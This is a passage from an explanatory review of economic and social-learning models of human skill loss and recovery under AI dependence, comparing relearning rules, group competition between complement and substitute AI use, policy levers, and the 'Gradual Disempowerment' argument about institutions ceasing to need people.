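The speed of learning is the same in every row, so the difference between 14 weeks and never comes entirely from the choice of rule and the value of τ or ε. None of the three papers tests its rule against data on people relearning a skill after relying on AI.

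The choice of rule for how skill grows also affects how long a suspension of AI use must last. In the main example by Frigerio and colleagues, the AI benefit is 0.6, so nobody gains by resuming use once their skill has passed 0.6. Skill takes 18 weeks to pass that level at a constant rate, and about 100 weeks under the proportional rule with ε at 0.01. With a ceiling of 0.25, skill never gets there, and the suspension fails for the same reason as one in which the environment never readjusts.

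The versions that rule out recovery can also imply that nobody could have learned the skill in the first place. If ε is zero, someone with no skill can never acquire any. Park and colleagues avoid this by setting ε to 0.01, but a beginner then takes exactly as long to learn the skill as someone who has forgotten everything takes to relearn it. So if schools can still turn beginners into competent workers, a population that has lost a skill can get it back in about the time it takes to train a beginner.

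Park and colleagues nevertheless predict that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. Their equation does not support this. In it, full skill falls to 1% in 153 time units. If those units equal a decade, a person would regain half of full skill in about five years and 90% in about eight.

Their argument about institutions is stronger. They suggest an ε of about 0.25 for an individual who retains traces of a skill, and 0.01 for an institution that has lost it. A nurse who has forgotten a procedure can ask a colleague, but if the whole hospital has forgotten it and nobody wrote it down, there is nobody to ask. They recommend keeping ε above roughly 0.10 through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Someone starting from nothing would then reach half of full skill in 45 weeks instead of 92.

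The ceiling is harder to defend as a rule about recovery, because a driver whose satellite navigation breaks can buy a map. If the map raises the ceiling from 0.25 to 0.93, the driver reaches half of full skill in 15 weeks, despite having learned nothing from the old device. The ceiling is an obstacle to recovery only where no better tool or teacher is available.

All three rules treat a former expert the same as a beginner with the same present skill. Krakauer discusses a theory of memory that distinguishes them, in which people can lose access to something they still have in storage. A former expert's skill could then come back quickly if the tool were withdrawn early enough. This fits the old experiments in which trained people regained an unused skill within minutes, so the rules may overestimate how long experts would take to recover. People who have always worked with AI would have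 no stored skill to regain.

People might also escape by learning something else. Park and colleagues tested this in a model where each person has two skills and a fixed amount of time. When AI took over one skill and people spent the freed time on the other, their average skill ended up slightly higher than before, but both skills collapsed when AI became good at both. In this model, moving to other work therefore helps only temporarily at best, and the benefit may not last long because AI now improves at many kinds of work at once.

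### Competition between groups

The remedies so far need somebody to apply them. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, by Qiankun Zhong and colleagues, examines a process that might work without anybody planning it, in which groups that use AI badly fall behind and copy groups that use it well.

The model builds on Henrich's, in which people copy the most skilled. People can use AI as a complement, where they ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, or as a substitute, where AI produces most of the result. In the model, AI makes people's copies better on average but more alike, and both effects are stronger when AI is a substitute.

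In the first comparison, a complement reduces the typical copying error by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, and a substitute reduces both by 50%. With 1,000 people, an initial error of 1 and an initial spread of 0.5, the model's formulas give these results:

| Use of AI | Average person's distance below the best person copied | Rise in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 2.74 |
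| Complement | 0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.36 | 1.37 |

Each person does best by using AI as a substitute, whatever others do. A population of substitute users improves only half as fast, because it produces fewer exceptional copies for the next generation to learn from. In the simulations, substitute users led at first, and complement users overtook them after 18 generations. But when everyone could copy anyone else's way of using AI, substitution was the only strategy of the three to survive.

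Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10% of its members using AI as a complement, and one with 10% using it as a substitute. People learned skills within their own group but could copy anybody's way of using AI. In one run, people looked only at their own group 85% of the time, and complement use eventually spread through all three groups. The boundary slowed the spread of substitution long enough for the complement group's faster progress to show. In a broader test of 100 runs with different values, complement use prevailed only when people looked only at their own group more than about 90% of the time.

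Few workplaces are that closed. Employees change jobs, talk to friends in other companies and read about what competitors do. Strong boundaries would also slow the spread of good ideas, a drawback missing from the model because people in it never learn skills from another group. And the process takes many generations of learning. If each intake of trainees counts as a generation, 18 generations might take 18 years.

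Group competition also doesn't lead back to working without AI. In one pair of examples from the broader test, complement use reduces the copying error by 20% and the spread by 50%. By the same formula, this slows progress in any population that would have improved without AI. Complement use can still win, because its users do better than non-users in each generation and the habit becomes more common within every group. Competition between groups therefore selects the less damaging of two ways of using AI, even if using none would be better for the group in the long run.

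Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often cite Henrich's model but have seldom tested it directly. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured AI's long-term effect on social learning. To preserve differences between groups, they recommend building several specialised AI models and training them on more varied data. This may conflict with the goal of making AI use reversible, because in the model by Frigerio and colleagues, more varied AI output makes high adoption harder to undo.

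### Who could act

Each lever works in some models and not in others, and most have a cost.

| Lever | What it changes | Where it works | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price for AI | Intrinsic advantage | Two-equation example; Frigerio and colleagues | Also discourages uses where AI is better |
| Good service for people without AI | Feedback strength | Two-equation example | Cost of running two systems |
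| Suspension | Adoption, then the environment | Two-equation example, if the environment readjusts | Loss of AI's benefits while it lasts |
| AI that keeps users practising | Skill that users retain | Frigerio and colleagues | Probably slower work |
| Rewards for original work | Crowding | Frigerio and colleagues | Can split workers into skilled and unskilled |
| Sticking with one way of working for longer | Skill gap between users and non-users | Frigerio and colleagues | The same split |
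| Less access to AI | Availability | Krakauer | Little recovery if the tool is opaque |
| Teaching the skill before the tool | Starting skill | Krakauer | No help to people already dependent |
| Compulsory work without AI | Amount of practice | Park and colleagues | About 20% less output on those days, by their estimate |
| Teachers, manuals and apprenticeships | Relearning from nothing | Park and colleagues | Cost of maintaining a seldom-used skill |
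| Stronger boundaries between groups | Whom people copy | Zhong and colleagues | Good ideas spread more slowly |

A person acting alone can rebuild their skills but cannot change a shared environment. An employer can do more, because it controls training, software and how much work its staff do without AI. But it has to pay for this itself, and competitors that don't follow may undercut it in the meantime.

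Bodies that set rules for a whole field avoid this problem. A conference that caps submissions applies the cap to every author. In aviation, the US regulator has issued safety notices recommending that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight, which Park and colleagues cite as a precedent for compulsory practice. Flying a quiet stretch by hand puts an airline at little disadvantage to those that ignore the advice, but a law firm that drafted a fifth of its contracts without AI would be at a noticeable disadvantage.

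Governments could tax AI, protect services for people who don't use it, or suspend its use in schools and public offices. A nine-year suspension would outlast most elected governments, so a later government could end it just before it worked. A permanent rule that keeps a telephone line open would be politically easier, and it reduces the feedback as long as it is in force.

AI companies directly control several levers, such as their prices and whether a product gives hints or answers. But using most of the levers in the table would reduce their sales, so they have little reason to do so unless customers ask or the law requires it. Schools have less to lose. They already decide when pupils may use a calculator, and they can teach a skill before introducing the tool without any agreement among competitors.

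Acting early is easier, because preventing high adoption takes a smaller change in a than ending it does. Park and colleagues suggest watching for slower recovery from small disturbances and greater variation, two signs that ecologists use to predict sudden change. An employer could record how long staff take to return to their normal pace during each AI outage. Recovery that took longer each time might be a warning, though nobody has shown that these signs appear before people become dependent on AI.

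After that, the cheapest moment to leave is when a contract or a machine needs replacing, as with Seoul's highway.

### Whether anyone would want to

The models assume that somebody outside the loop can change prices, rules and training. In practice, governments and employers are part of the environment that AI changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as these institutions come to need people less, they may lose their reasons to act in people's interests.

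Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because these systems cannot run without people. For more than a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending, which mostly depends on those wages, makes up around 70% of GDP. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights.

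If AI replaces most of this labour, the dependence weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate or represent its citizens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Even the expectation of automation can reduce training, because firms and workers don't want to invest in skills that AI may soon make unnecessary. Less training makes AI more necessary later. In Park and colleagues' model, it would also lower ε, because fewer people would be left to teach.

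Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who notice and resist may still fail, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. A government might protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. In terms of the two equations, the ability to change a or g would shrink as e grew. There could then be an escape condition that nobody had both the power and the motive to meet. That would come close to irreversible dependence, even though people could still relearn every skill.

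Kulveit and colleagues note that in the past, practices that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to competing ones. This limited the damage, but only because communities depended on their members. In the model by Zhong and colleagues, a group that relies too much on AI falls behind because its people become less skilled. But if AI supplied most of a group's performance, the group could keep outcompeting others while its members became less and less capable.

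*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and does not estimate how quickly any of this would happen. Its economic case mostly concerns AI that does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people. Such AI would spread because it is better or cheaper, and suspending it would not make people want to give it up. People would lose bargaining power, though this is uncertain because those who do no paid work do not always lose influence. Pensioners are a powerful group of voters in many countries, although those countries still need other people to work. Norway has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil.

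*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This matters for escape because any interruption would give institutions time to respond, though AI's recent progress shows little sign of one.

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold a more moderate view that does not depend on an interruption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects are felt. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. On this view, a model that can do an accountant's job does not replace the accountant until firms have reorganised their work, and people can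 influence how firms do that.

In the two-equation example, slow adjustment gives a fashion for AI time to die out, but it also lengthens the suspension needed later. So if Kapoor and colleagues are right that adjustment is slow, lock-in should be easier to prevent but take longer to undo.

The disagreement is partly about what happens to organisations that hold back. If competition works as Kulveit and colleagues expect, firms that keep people in charge of important decisions should lose business to firms that hand those decisions to AI, and labour's share of income should eventually fall well below 60%. If reorganisation is the main constraint, many cautious firms should survive for years, and firms with access to the same AI models should get very different results. Comparing such firms would be informative now, while many are still cautious.
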